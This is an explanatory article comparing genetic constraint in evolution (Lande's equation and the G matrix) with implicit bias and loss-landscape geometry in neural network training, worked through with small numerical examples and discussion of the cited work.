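# Genetic constraint as an analogue for implicit bias and landscape geometry in neural network training

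## What are genetic constraint and implicit bias?

Genetic constraint is the limit that a population's heritable variation places on its evolution by natural selection. Selection may favour longer legs in a population of lizards, but legs lengthen over the generations only if some lizards carry genes for longer legs than others do. Neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind most current artificial intelligence, can usually fit their training examples in many ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to produce some of these fits far more readily than others, even when all of them match the examples equally well.

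Genetic constraint and implicit bias both concern processes that improve some quantity in small steps. Natural selection improves fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves, and training improves a network's score on its task. Both ideas give a reason to doubt that this quantity alone determines the result. This matters in practice for networks, because developers choose the score and then have to guess what sort of system training will produce.

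### Traits, selection and the G matrix

An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants (alleles) it carries. A trait is any measurable property of the organism, such as body length, the number of eggs in a clutch or the boldness of a nestling. Individuals differ in their traits partly because of food, weather and accidents, and these differences are mostly not inherited. Genetic differences can be inherited, but not all of them are passed on dependably, because an effect that needs a particular combination of alleles tends to vanish when sexual reproduction breaks up the combination. The genetic variation that is passed on dependably is called the additive genetic variance. *Evolvability* (Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the capacity to evolve, describes it as the variation from alleles whose effects simply add up, whatever their context.

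Variances alone can't describe the genetic variation in more than one trait, because genes that lengthen wings may also tend to lengthen legs. The G matrix, or G, is a square table with the additive genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere. It contains three distinct numbers for two traits and fifty-five for ten.

A second object, the selection gradient β, describes selection. It is a list with one entry for each trait, giving how steeply relative fitness rises as that trait increases while the other measured traits stay fixed. An entry of zero therefore means that the trait does not itself affect an organism's success, even if successful organisms tend to have more of it.

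In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande joined the two in one equation:

Δz = Gβ

Here z is the vector of average trait values in the population and Δz is its change over one generation. The equation and a later method for estimating β in wild populations set off what Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, call a small boom in estimates of G and β. They add that biologists have rarely estimated both in the same population, so there are fewer direct checks of the whole equation in the wild than the size of the literature suggests.

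Suppose that two traits each have an additive genetic variance of 1 and that their covariance is 0.8. Selection of strength 1 acts on the first trait alone, so β = (1, 0). The first trait changes by 1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 and the second by 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.8, so the population moves by (1, 0.8). The second trait rises even though having more of it did not help any organism survive or breed. Biologists call this a correlated response, meaning a change in one trait caused by selection on another. A common cause is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits.

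A correlated response can even outweigh direct selection. Let β = (1, −0.5), so that organisms now do better with *less* of the second trait. The response is (0.6, 0.3), so the second trait still increases. Anyone who saw only the outcome would conclude that selection had favoured both traits. Average fitness still improves, since the gain from the first trait exceeds the loss from the second. This holds in general, at least for small steps, because G can turn the response away from the direction of selection by up to a right angle but cannot reverse it.

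Brain and body size may be coupled in this way. Grabowski (2016) reports that Lande was the first to explore how the genetic correlation between them affected the evolution of hominins, the lineage that includes humans. If the correlation was strong, selection for larger bodies alone would also have enlarged brains, or vice versa, and neither could easily have changed without the other. A large brain would then be weaker evidence than it seems that selection favoured large brains.

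### Absolute and relative constraint

The same G can allow a large response to selection in one direction and a small response in another. With the variances still at 1 and the covariance still at 0.8, selection for an increase in both traits, β = (1, 1), produces a response of (1.8, 1.8). Selection of the same strength for more of the first trait and less of the second, β = (1, −1), produces a response of (0.2, −0.2), which is one ninth as large. This is a relative constraint, because variation in that direction exists but is scarce. If the covariance rises to 1, the response to β = (1, −1) becomes (0, 0), and stronger selection in that direction still does not move the population. This is an absolute constraint, because there is no additive genetic variance in that direction.

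Each trait still has a variance of 1 in this last case, so a biologist who measured the traits one at a time would miss the constraint. Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009), in *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, expect absolute constraints to lie mostly in combinations of traits, because large studies have seldom failed to find genetic variation in a single trait. For example, a population might lack the genetic variation needed to increase fecundity and viability together. Soybean breeders face a milder constraint. Pélabon and colleagues mention that breeders would like to raise the protein and oil content of the seeds together, but the two have a negative genetic correlation. In the two-trait example, whose numbers are illustrative and not measurements on soybeans, changing the covariance to −0.8 and selecting for both traits yields a gain of 0.2 in each, compared with 1 if the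 traits were uncorrelated.

In Gomulkiewicz and Houle's model, a relative constraint slows adaptation but does not prevent it in the long run. The model follows a single trait with a single best value, where fitness falls off along a bell curve on either side. The distance to the optimum shrinks each generation by a fixed fraction proportional to the additive genetic variance, so the population eventually gets there unless that variance is zero. For a typical width of the bell curve, which they take very roughly from published surveys, their formula implies that a trait with a heritability of 0.1 (one tenth of its total variance is additive genetic) closes about 1.5 per cent of the remaining distance per generation and needs some 45 generations to get halfway. A trait with a heritability of 0.3 needs about 15.

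A relative constraint can become absolute in practice if the population goes extinct before it adapts. This can happen when a population far from its optimum shrinks for too long, or when the optimum keeps moving and the population can't keep up. Gomulkiewicz and Houle therefore use the term "nearly null space" for the set of directions in which variation exists but is too scarce for the population to adapt in time.

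The amount of genetic variation differs greatly between traits. Pélabon and colleagues reproduce a compilation of more than 2,600 estimates, converted into the number of generations a trait would take to double if selection on it were as strong as selection on fitness. The median is 715 generations for measures of length and 30 for fertility. These figures assume that genetic variance stays constant as the trait evolves, which it often does not. When researchers selected zebrafish for higher and for lower heat tolerance, the two sets of lines responded very unequally, possibly because biochemistry limits tolerance of high temperatures. Lande's equation is therefore most reliable over one or a few generations, and iterating it over hundreds requires a further assumption about G.

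### The phenotypic gambit

A large part of biology leaves G out. Researchers who study animal behaviour commonly ask which behaviour would produce the most offspring and expect animals to do roughly that. This practice relies on what the biologist Alan Grafen named the phenotypic gambit in 1984, the working assumption that one can predict traits from what selection favours while ignoring the underlying genetics. Osinga and Marshall describe it as modelling selection on traits as if a single gene controlled them and each organism carried one copy, so that offspring resemble their parents. According to *Beyond the phenotypic gambit* (Springer, Crespi and Swanson, 2011), optimality models treat the mechanism of inheritance as irrelevant to where selection ends up, even if it affects the path there.

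Lande's equation lends this some support. If there is genetic variance in every direction, Gβ is zero only where the selection gradient β is zero, so a population under selection alone stops evolving only there. On a fitness landscape with one peak, that point is the peak. G affects the speed and the route but not the endpoint, so a biologist interested only in the endpoint can ignore it.

The gambit has also worked better than a critic might expect. In *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, West, Dall and colleagues list quantitative successes that include the eight or nine eggs in a great tit's clutch and the 36 minutes for which male dung flies copulate. They argue that deliberately neglecting genetic and physiological mechanism helped biologists find rules that hold from viruses to birds. They also describe where adaptation falls short. Females of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*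 should adjust the sex ratio of their offspring to the number of other females laying nearby, but they can miscount because they detect the others' eggs rather than the females themselves. Fig wasps get further from the best sex ratio in conditions that their species rarely meets. In both cases the general prediction still holds but is inaccurate in detail.

Genetic constraint has worse effects when a premise of the argument from Lande's equation fails. With an absolute constraint, Gβ can be zero while β is not, so the population stops short of the peak even though selection still favours change. With a relative constraint, the population may go extinct before it reaches the peak. If the landscape has several peaks, G can deflect the population from one towards another, and it may settle on a peak that is not the highest, even with unlimited time.

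The gambit can also fail because of how traits are inherited, even when there is no shortage of variation. In the textbook case, organisms with two different alleles of a gene (Aa) do best, while AA and aa do equally badly. Under random mating, selection holds the two alleles at equal frequencies, so half of every new generation is AA or aa. Aa never makes up more than half of newborns because it does not breed true. Rubin (2016) argues more broadly in *The phenotypic gambit* that, in game-theoretic models of evolution, the map from genotype to trait can qualitatively change the course of evolution, and that predictions that ignore genetics do not robustly match the actual dynamics, even in the long term.

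Some biologists use the phrase more loosely, to mean the assumption that observed correlations between traits can stand in for genetic correlations, which are hard to estimate. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* notes that researchers have considered this substitution good for morphological and behavioural traits but rarely for life-history traits. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* tested it on blue tit nestlings and found it adequate for the traits as a set. But for one pair, aggression when handled and docility, the observed correlation was −0.46 and the genetic correlation −0.75, so predicting correlated responses from the observed correlation would have underestimated them. This looser sense concerns how to measure G. From here on, "the gambit" has Grafen's sense, a bet that G does not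 matter to the outcome.

### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a probability for each possible label or next word. Its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine how it computes the output. A large network has billions of them. In the comparison with biology, parameters correspond roughly to the genotype, and outputs or behaviours to traits.

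Developers train a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples, and then lowering it. The usual method is gradient descent. A computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, shifts all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats the procedure many times over. Since the outputs share parameters, a step that corrects one output generally shifts others too. (The tangent kernel, a table of these side effects, has a role close to that of G.)

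Reinforcement learning trains a network on tasks where nobody supplies the right answer. The network acts, a program or a human rater gives the result a reward, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make high-reward actions more probable. In either form of training, the training objective is the loss or reward that the procedure optimizes.

Many different parameter values can give a model the same loss. For example, suppose we train a straight line, y = ax + b, on one example, where x = 1 and y = 2. Infinitely many pairs of a and b fit it perfectly, because they only need to satisfy a + b = 2. These include a flat line (a = 0, b = 2) and a steep one (a = 2, b = 0). At x = 3, the flat line gives 2 and the steep one gives 6, and the training example provides no basis for choosing between them.

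The same counting applies to networks. If the output is a single number, each training example imposes one equation on the parameters. A network with a million parameters trained on 50,000 examples has 950,000 more unknowns than equations, so if it can fit the examples perfectly, the solutions typically form a family with 950,000 dimensions. Some of this freedom is harmless. For example, swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. But much of it resembles the freedom of the line, where different parameters give identical outputs on the training examples and different outputs elsewhere.

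Large language models are a less clear case. Developers usually train them first on more words than the models have parameters, and no model can fit the text perfectly because the same opening words can have different continuations. Rather different models can still reach nearly the same loss. Later rounds of training use much smaller sets of examples, so the models again have more parameters than data.

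Gradient descent on the line, starting from a = b = 0, nevertheless stops at a = b = 1 and so predicts 4 at x = 3. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The bias is implicit because it is not written into the loss. In the line example, no term in the loss rewards equal values of a and b.

### When is the target enough?

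In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) writes the biologist's idea of optimization as a formal problem: given a set of possible phenotypes (whole collections of traits) and a function that assigns a fitness to each, find the phenotype with the highest fitness. One advantage, he remarks, is that biologists can then discuss the problem without claiming that the population solves it. A loss function likewise poses an optimization problem. It defines what would count as a good network, but whether training produces one, and which one, are separate questions.

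In both evolution and training, we can ask when knowing the target is enough to predict the result. In biology, Lande's equation implies that it is enough if there is one peak, variation in every direction, and enough time for the population to evolve. An overparameterized network, one with more parameters than its data can determine, fails the first condition because its best solutions form a ridge, a connected set of different parameter values that all have the same lowest loss. Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, but the gradient is zero everywhere on the ridge, so a zero gradient does not determine where on the ridge it stops.

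If training succeeds, the training objective still predicts the outputs on the training examples, because every perfect fit gives the same outputs there. It also predicts the output for any new input on which all the perfect fits give the same answer. The line has no such input, because its value anywhere other than x = 1 depends entirely on where along the ridge the procedure stops.

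## Does the G matrix have an exact counterpart in a neural network?

After gradient descent on a single training example at x = 1, the line y = ax + b predicted 4 at x = 3. A small table of numbers accounts for this prediction and has the same position in the equation for training as G has in Lande's equation.

If a rises slightly, the line's output at x = 1 rises by the same amount and its output at x = 3 by three times as much. If b rises, both outputs rise equally. The Jacobian J contains these sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each parameter, so its rows here are (1, 1) and (3, 1). Multiplying J by its transpose gives the tangent kernel, Θ = JJᵀ, with rows (2, 4) and (4, 10). The first row shows that a correction at x = 1 moves the output there at rate 2 and the output at x = 3 at rate 4. Training that raises the first output from 0 to 2 therefore raises the second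 from 0 to 4. There was no training example at x = 3, so a biologist would call all of the second output's movement a correlated response.

### The two equations side by side

On the biological side, let θ be the list of an organism's heritable gene effects and z the traits that develop from them. Individuals differ slightly in θ, and M is the covariance matrix of these differences. A small change δ in the gene effects changes the traits by about Jδ, where J now holds the sensitivity of each trait to each gene effect. The standard rule for the covariance of a linear function then gives

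G = J M Jᵀ

and Lande's equation becomes

Δz = J M Jᵀ β

Read from right to left, the right-hand side first converts selection on traits into selection on gene effects (Jᵀβ). M then turns that into a change in the average gene effects, and J turns this change into a change in traits.

For a network, let β be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, so that it points in the direction in which the outputs should move. By the chain rule, the loss falls fastest when the parameters move in the direction Jᵀβ. A gradient step of size η changes them by ηJᵀβ and therefore changes the outputs by about

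Δz = η J Jᵀ β = η Θ β

The two equations coincide if M = ηI, where I is the identity matrix, and G then equals ηΘ. This condition requires every gene effect to vary by the same amount in the population and independently of the others. If the gene effects vary unequally or together, M corresponds to ηP, where P is a preconditioner, a matrix that some optimizers use to rescale the gradient before taking a step. The correspondence holds because a preconditioned step changes the outputs by ηJPJᵀβ.

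Suppose there are three parameters and two outputs, and the rows of J are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The first parameter affects both outputs, the second affects only the second output, and the third affects only the first output. JJᵀ has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). If there is pressure on the second output alone, so β = (0, 1), a step of size 1 changes the parameters by (1, 1, 0) and the outputs by (2, 2). The first output changes as much as the second, even though there is no pressure on the first.

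If M has 1, 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the second parameter moves four times as far. The parameters change by (1, 4, 0) and the outputs by (2, 5). If M has 0, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, the first parameter does not move, and the outputs change by (0, 1). The side effect disappears although J is the same. The biological equivalent is a population in which everyone carries the same version of the pleiotropic gene. The gene still affects both traits, but a breeder would find no genetic correlation between them.

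A change of units can have the same effect as a preconditioner. Suppose the program stores half the second parameter's value and doubles it before use. The parameter's column in J changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), JJᵀ becomes (5, 2) and (2, 5), and plain gradient descent now moves the outputs by (2, 5). We can absorb any M into J in this way. Every possible G matrix therefore equals the tangent kernel of some imaginary network, so no measurement of G could show that the match fails.

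For a real network, the code fixes the units, and a developer can inspect J and P separately. A biologist who has measured only G can't separate them, so a strong genetic correlation might mean that most genes affect both traits, or that the few that affect both happen to be the ones that vary.

### From outputs to behaviours

A language model has a separate output for every possible next word after every possible text, and few of these are interesting alone. People who study such models care about broader properties, such as how often a model refuses a request or how many of its answers are correct. Suppose we compute several such behaviours y from the outputs z, and let D be the table of how much each behaviour changes when each output changes slightly. The sensitivities of the behaviours to the parameters are then DJ, so the kernel between behaviours is

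K = D J Jᵀ Dᵀ = D Θ Dᵀ

*DNN-Based Topology Optimisation* (2021) contains a derivation of this kind for networks that design physical structures. A function maps the network's raw outputs to values between 0 and 1, and the equation for the final design has the tangent kernel between two copies of D. G transforms in the same way, becoming DGDᵀ when a biologist replaces the traits z with Dz.

In the three-parameter example, let one behaviour be the sum of the two outputs and the other be the first output minus the second. K then has rows (11, 3) and (3, 3), so pressure to increase the difference increases the sum by the same amount. Each entry of K is also the inner product of two behaviours' gradients with respect to the parameters. For ten behaviours, a developer can compute all fifty-five distinct entries from ten gradients, without further training. If the optimizer has a preconditioner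 P, then P goes between the two gradients in each product.

This kernel predicts how the behaviours change only if the loss depends on the behaviours alone. If the loss also depends on outputs that the behaviours do not capture, the prediction requires the full β, and the behaviours change by ηDΘβ. Biologists face the same difficulty when selection acts on an unmeasured trait.

The scale we use to score a behaviour also matters. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p, and one parameter controls p through a logistic curve. Then p changes with the parameter at rate p(1 − p), and the kernel entry for p is the square of that rate, p²(1 − p)². If refusing earns one more unit of reward than complying, a gradient step on the average reward with learning rate η raises p by ηp²(1 − p)².

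In a large asexual population where a fraction p of individuals carry a variant with a small fitness advantage s, the variance in who carries it is p(1 − p), and the fraction grows by about sp(1 − p) per generation. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the population's response becomes about 25 times weaker and the network's about 640 times weaker. Training on reward therefore increases the frequency of a rare behaviour much more slowly than natural selection increases that of a rare variant, even though both follow an equation of the same form.

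The difference lies in M. The natural gradient rescales each step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, which in this example means dividing the parameter's step by p(1 − p). With that preconditioner, p rises by ηp(1 − p), as in the population. Real networks have many parameters that affect p, but the factor p²(1 − p)² remains under plain gradient descent.

### How strong are the claims of equivalence?

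*Direct From Darwin* (2026), which derives optimizers from evolutionary theory, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". In the earlier two-trait example, though, fitness rose fastest in the direction β = (1, −0.5), while the response was (0.6, 0.3). That response is in the steepest direction if we measure distance using G, so that a move counts as short when there is plenty of variation in that direction.

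*Fruit of Preterition*, a set of informal mathematical notes written with the language model Claude, makes the boldest claim, that G and the tangent kernel are "the same object up to a mutational metric". In the notes, M is the covariance of mutations, so it describes only new variation. The G in Lande's equation describes all the heritable variation in the population, most of which may be old. Even if mutation supplied variation equally in every direction, selection would remove it faster in some directions than in others, leaving G unequal.

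There is a case in which the mutational reading is right. Consider a parent that leaves one exact copy and one mutant, of which only one survives. The mutant differs from the parent by a tiny change δ in its gene effects. Suppose its chance of surviving is one half plus a small constant k times its fitness advantage. For a tiny mutation this advantage is δ multiplied by the slope of fitness, ∇F. If we average the change over many such contests, counting it as zero when the copy wins, the "one half" contributes nothing, because mutations in opposite directions cancel. What remains is an average step of

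k M ∇F

where M is the covariance of the mutations. If mutations are equally likely in all directions, the average step points straight up the fitness slope, although nothing in the process has computed a slope. If they are not, M acts as a preconditioner.

This equivalence requires a fixed fitness function, a genome of fixed length whose values vary continuously, and very small mutations. It also requires that mutants compete one at a time, without recombination. A larger population also works if every mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. The equivalence can also hold when several mutations spread at once, provided recombination is thorough, because in the limit of tiny effects each mutation then spreads or disappears independently of the others. No real population satisfies all the conditions, because DNA consists of discrete letters and the fitness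 of many traits depends on what other individuals do.

*Direct From Darwin* reports two results of this type. Work published in 2021 found that randomly mutating a network's weights approximates gradient descent in the presence of Gaussian noise. Work from 2023 turned the Gillespie–Orr model, a population-genetic model of adaptation, into a family of evolutionary algorithms and showed that they match stochastic gradient descent in a limit. Stochastic gradient descent is the usual form of gradient descent, and it estimates the slope from a random batch of examples at each step. But these algorithms don't track a changing covariance, and *Direct From Darwin* argues that they therefore can't produce preconditioned methods such as Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. This is a serious gap for a comparison with G, since G is interesting mostly because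 its covariance is unequal and changes.

Stochastic gradient descent and selection among random mutants can also have very different noise even when their average steps are equal. Suppose two parameters have no effect on the average loss, but every training example that pushes one up also pushes the other up. Stochastic gradient descent will then move them together. Selection among random mutants will move them independently, because a mutation that raises one and lowers the other is as likely as a mutation that raises both. The noise can also differ greatly in size. In a space of a million parameters, a mutation in a random direction typically has only about a thousandth of its length along the gradient, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

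*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nonetheless classifies stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection on the parameters, while acknowledging the objection that the variation is not completely random because the gradient biases it. The objection has force because the gradient already sets the direction of each proposed step, and there is usually no rival to eliminate. In the mutation model, variation is blind and the direction comes from which variants survive.

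Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the most general claim. His starting point is the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts. The first is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, and the second covers any change between parent and offspring. From this he obtains

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

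Here f is a force, usually the slope of performance, and M is a matrix that rescales it. The term b covers influences such as momentum, the tendency of some optimizers to continue in the direction of their recent steps, and ξ is noise. For natural selection M is the covariance matrix of the population. For gradient descent it is ηI, and for Newton's method it is the inverse of the table of second derivatives. Adam combines a diagonal M, estimated from past gradients, with momentum. (Frank also interprets covariance as inverse curvature, which bears on why some directions change faster than others.)

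Frank describes this law as "not an empirical hypothesis" and, when he completes the derivation, as simply a notational partition of change, so no observation of an animal or a network could contradict it. His framework does show where the two processes differ, since natural processes set M in a population, whereas an algorithm's designer chooses it.

Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives the relation G = JMJᵀ differently. He places discrete gene sequences in a continuous space, assumes that a smooth function maps them to traits, and treats that function as linear near the population's average. He then equates the population's covariance with the inverse of a metric (a rule for measuring distance), which turns Lande's equation into gradient ascent under that metric. This assumes that the population spreads equally in every direction when the metric is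 used to measure distance. That comes close to defining distance by the covariance, so it explains little about why a population varies more in one direction than another.

Vanchurin also assumes that offspring resemble their parents perfectly on average, which lets him use the covariance of the traits themselves. With a heritability of 0.3, this assumption would overstate a single trait's response to selection more than threefold. Lande's equation uses only additive genetic variance, so it avoids this error.

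Vanchurin puts the effective rank of measured genotypic covariance matrices, roughly the number of independent directions that hold most of the variation, at about 100 in many cases, for genomes about a billion letters long. If M were a multiple of the identity, the effective rank would equal the genome length, so this is strong evidence that it isn't. The plain tangent kernel is then a poor model of G, and a kernel with a very uneven preconditioner would be better.

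### Populations and single parameter vectors

A population contains many genotypes, while a network in training usually has one set of parameter values. Frank connects them by taking the limit in which all members of the population are nearly identical. The regression of fitness on traits then becomes an ordinary gradient, and the equation describes a single vector. But the covariance shrinks towards zero in the same limit, so M has to come from something else, which in gradient descent is the step size.

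This difference matters once selection continues for more than one generation. Suppose half of a large asexual population has a trait value of 0 and half has a value of 2, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. The trait has a variance of 1, and its average rises from 1 to 1.2 in one generation. If the fitness ratio stays the same for ten generations, about 98 per cent of the population will have the value 2 and the variance will be about 0.07. The average then rises by only 0.011 in the next generation, because almost every individual already has the higher value.

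Frank makes this point about biology in general. Strong selection reduces the variance in the direction it favours, which weakens further response in that direction, and mutation may take a long time to restore the variance. He contrasts this with CMA-ES, an algorithm that keeps a cloud of candidate solutions, moves its centre towards the best of them and adjusts its shape. CMA-ES has a population and a covariance matrix, but it is designed to maintain enough variance to keep searching.

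Gradient descent does not use up Θ in this way. If J is constant, as it is for the straight line, the outputs respond to a given β as strongly on the ten-thousandth step as on the first. Training slows because β shrinks as the outputs approach their targets. If the developers then change the targets, the outputs move at the original rate. By contrast, a population that has lost the value 0 can't return to it until mutation or migration reintroduces it.

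There are partial exceptions. A probability close to 1 responds weakly to training in either direction because of the factor p²(1 − p)². This weak response can look like exhausted variation even when the log-odds are still easy to move. In most real networks, J changes during training, so Θ can grow or shrink in particular directions, but training steps do not deplete Θ merely by using it.

The difference is greatest when the genetic constraint is absolute. In the three-parameter example, suppose only the first gene effect varies in the population, so M has 1, 0 and 0 on its diagonal. The traits can then move only along the line (2, 1), and selection in the direction β = (1, −2) produces no response. Plain gradient descent with the same J changes the outputs by (1, −2), exactly in the direction of the pressure, because it can change the second and third parameters even if they don't already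 vary in a population.

A biologist who finds a direction without genetic variance should ask whether the organism's development rules out the change or the population merely lacks the necessary variants. New mutations can supply missing variants, but they can't by themselves remove a developmental constraint. A network trained with plain gradient descent faces only the counterpart of the developmental constraint, at least locally.

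*Fruit of Preterition* distinguishes such constraints from neutral directions, which are directions in parameter space that have no effect on the traits. An earlier version confused the two. The three-parameter example has one neutral direction, since changing the parameters by (1, −1, −2) leaves both outputs unchanged, but it has no constraint under plain gradient descent.

Mating and recombination can change G without altering any gene effect. Suppose each gene effect in the example has a variance of 1, but the two have a covariance of −0.5, so individuals with a high value of one tend to have a low value of the other. Selection on the second trait alone then moves the traits by (1, 1) instead of (2, 2). If the genes are on different chromosomes and mating is random, recombination halves this covariance in each generation. After one generation the response would be (1.5, 1.5), with no new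 mutation. Chance also changes G, because genetic drift removes about 1 per cent of the additive genetic variance per generation in an idealized population of 50 breeding adults. Ordinary gradient descent on one network has nothing that corresponds to mating or recombination, and its batch noise perturbs the parameters but does not remove variants from a population, as drift does.

G is also harder to measure than Θ. Biologists estimate G from the resemblance between relatives, often with wide margins of error, while a developer can calculate any entry of Θ directly from the network. Predictions about correlated responses should therefore be easier to test in networks, provided the tester accounts for the optimizer's preconditioner and momentum.

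### What can a shared equation show?

Both equations treat J as constant, which works only for small changes. Suppose a trait equals the product of two gene effects that are both 1. If each effect rises by 0.1, the linear approximation predicts that the trait will rise by 0.2, and the true rise is 0.21. If each rises by 1, the approximation predicts a rise of 2, but the true rise is 3. In a network the error depends on the length of the step, while in a population it also depends on how widely the individuals are spread, because the approximation has to hold across all of them. Vanchurin finds that the first correction to Lande's equation depends on the curvature of fitness multiplied by the skewness of the traits, so it vanishes if their distribution is symmetric.

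Within these limits, any result that uses only the form of the equation holds for both processes. For example, the first-order improvement from a step is βᵀGβ in a population and ηβᵀΘβ in a network, and neither can be negative. Θ, like G, can therefore turn the response at most 90 degrees away from β.

The form does not determine the entries of the matrix, though, and most of the interesting predictions depend on them. We can't infer from a strong genetic correlation between brain size and body size whether honesty and politeness have a large kernel entry in a language model. The form also does not determine how the matrix will change, how large the noise is, or where the process will end after thousands of steps. Two processes can obey the same equation at each moment and still diverge if one uses up its variance and the other does not.

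Frank's law also covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence. Sharing the law's form is therefore not good evidence that training resembles evolution in its long-run behaviour, since it would be equally good evidence that training resembles either of these.

Vanchurin goes furthest in treating evolution as learning, but he leaves open which learning algorithm it would be. In his framework, the algorithm depends on how the metric relates to the covariance of the random part of evolutionary change. One relation gives stochastic gradient descent, another gives the natural gradient, and one in between resembles Adam. Biologists have measured genetic covariance extensively, but he reports that nobody has directly measured the covariance of the random part. Measuring it would require records of evolving populations over many generations and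 a way to separate selection from chance.

The exact counterpart of G is therefore ηJPJᵀ, but only for a single small step without momentum. Using Θ alone also assumes that all parameters are equally free to move. That assumption is true by construction for plain gradient descent, false for Adam, and very far from true for the genomes in Vanchurin's figures.

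## Why do some directions change faster than others?

The matrix ηJPJᵀ gives the response to one small step. Over many steps, speed also depends on how sharply the loss or fitness curves, because this curvature determines how much gradient remains as the system approaches its target.

Suppose a loss has one parameter x and equals ½λx². Its minimum is at x = 0 and its curvature is λ. The slope at x is λx, so a gradient step of size η takes x to x − ηλx, or (1 − ηλ)x. Each step multiplies the error x by 1 − ηλ, so after n steps the fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of the initial error remains.

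With many parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a square table, the Hessian. Near a minimum, the errors along its eigenvectors shrink independently of one another, and each eigenvalue is the curvature λ in that direction. With η = 0.1, three such directions behave as follows:

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Error left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | less than one part in 10³⁰ |
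| 0.1 | 0.99 | about 37% |
| 0 | 1 | all of it |

If each error starts at 1, the loss falls from 2.55 to below 0.007, a drop of more than 99 per cent, but over a third of the error in the second direction remains. A developer who watched only the loss would think that training had almost finished. The loss does not change along the third direction, so gradient descent leaves that parameter where it started.

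### Rates in output space

The same calculation works for outputs. Let e be the difference between the outputs and their best values, and let H be the curvature of the loss in output space. Near the minimum, β = −He, so the update Δz = ηΘβ changes e to (I − ηΘH)e at each step. The rates of learning are therefore η times the eigenvalues of ΘH.

For a population near a single optimum, β = −Γe, where Γ is the curvature of the logarithm of average fitness in trait space, with the sign reversed so that a peak has positive curvature. Under Lande's equation, e becomes (I − GΓ)e after each generation, so the rates are the eigenvalues of GΓ. Both results assume that G and Γ stay constant.

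In the earlier two-trait example with a covariance of 0.8, G has an eigenvalue of 1.8 for changes that raise both traits together and 0.2 for changes that raise one and lower the other. If Γ is 0.05 in every direction, the population closes 9 per cent of the remaining distance per generation in the joint direction and 1 per cent in the opposed direction. After 50 generations, less than 1 per cent of the original distance remains in the joint direction, compared with about 60 per cent in the opposed direction. But if fitness were nine times as curved in the opposed direction, the population would close 9 per cent of the remaining distance per generation in both directions, because speed depends on both G and Γ.

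Unequal rates also make the population's path curve. Suppose both traits start at 0, the optimum is at (2, 0) and fitness is equally curved in every direction. After ten generations the traits average (0.71, 0.51), so the second trait has moved well away from its optimum, where it started. After 500 generations they average (1.99, 0.01). A biologist who compared the population with its ancestor early on would find that it had moved mostly in the direction with the most genetic variance. Much later, the population would be almost at the optimum.

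### Why G matches the kernel and not the Hessian

The Hessian and G can look like counterparts because a large eigenvalue means fast learning in the first and fast evolution in the second. *Fruit of Preterition* gives a decomposition that shows why they look alike. The Hessian of the loss in parameter space equals JᵀHJ plus a second term, which depends on how the map from parameters to outputs bends and on how much slope the loss still has. At a perfect fit the slope is zero, so only JᵀHJ remains.

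The matrices JᵀHJ and ΘH have the same nonzero eigenvalues. (The notes write the second matrix as JHJᵀ, but that product is defined only when there are as many outputs as parameters.) If the loss is half the squared error, H is the identity, so the kernel Θ and the Hessian have the same nonzero eigenvalues at a perfect fit.

Changing the loss can change the Hessian without changing the kernel. For the line y = ax + b with one training example at x = 1, the kernel entry and the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue are both 2. Counting that example five times in the loss raises the eigenvalue to 10 but leaves the kernel entry at 2. Similarly, a harsh winter can make fitness fall off more steeply around the optimum without immediately changing the genetic variance. G therefore corresponds to ηΘ, and Γ to H. The Hessian in parameter space mixes the two, because it contains both the sensitivities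 in J and the curvature of the target.

### Steep directions and inverse curvature

Plain gradient descent learns steep directions quickly because the gradient there is large for a given error. Newton's method removes this advantage by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. On the one-parameter loss, it divides the slope λx by λ and moves by x, reaching the minimum in one step whether λ is 5 or 0.1. The method fails only at λ = 0, where there is no inverse.

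Frank likens selection to this rescaling by inverse curvature, but he is referring to the curvature of the trait distribution in the population, whereas Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss. A narrower distribution is more sharply curved. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of its height has a curvature of one over the variance, so the inverse curvature is the variance, whatever the fitness landscape.

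Selection would act like Newton's method in the stronger sense only if G were proportional to the inverse of Γ, with the most variance where fitness is least curved. Stabilizing selection, which favours intermediate trait values, tends to move populations toward this pattern because it removes variation fastest where fitness is most curved. In a simple model of an asexual population, selection removes a variance of ΓG² from a trait each generation and mutation adds m. The two balance when G = √(m/Γ), so the rate of approach to a new optimum, GΓ, is √(mΓ). If mutation adds equal variance in two directions and fitness is a hundred times as curved in one of them, the population adapts ten times as fast in that direction. Plain gradient descent with equal kernel entries would learn that direction a hundred times as fast as the other.

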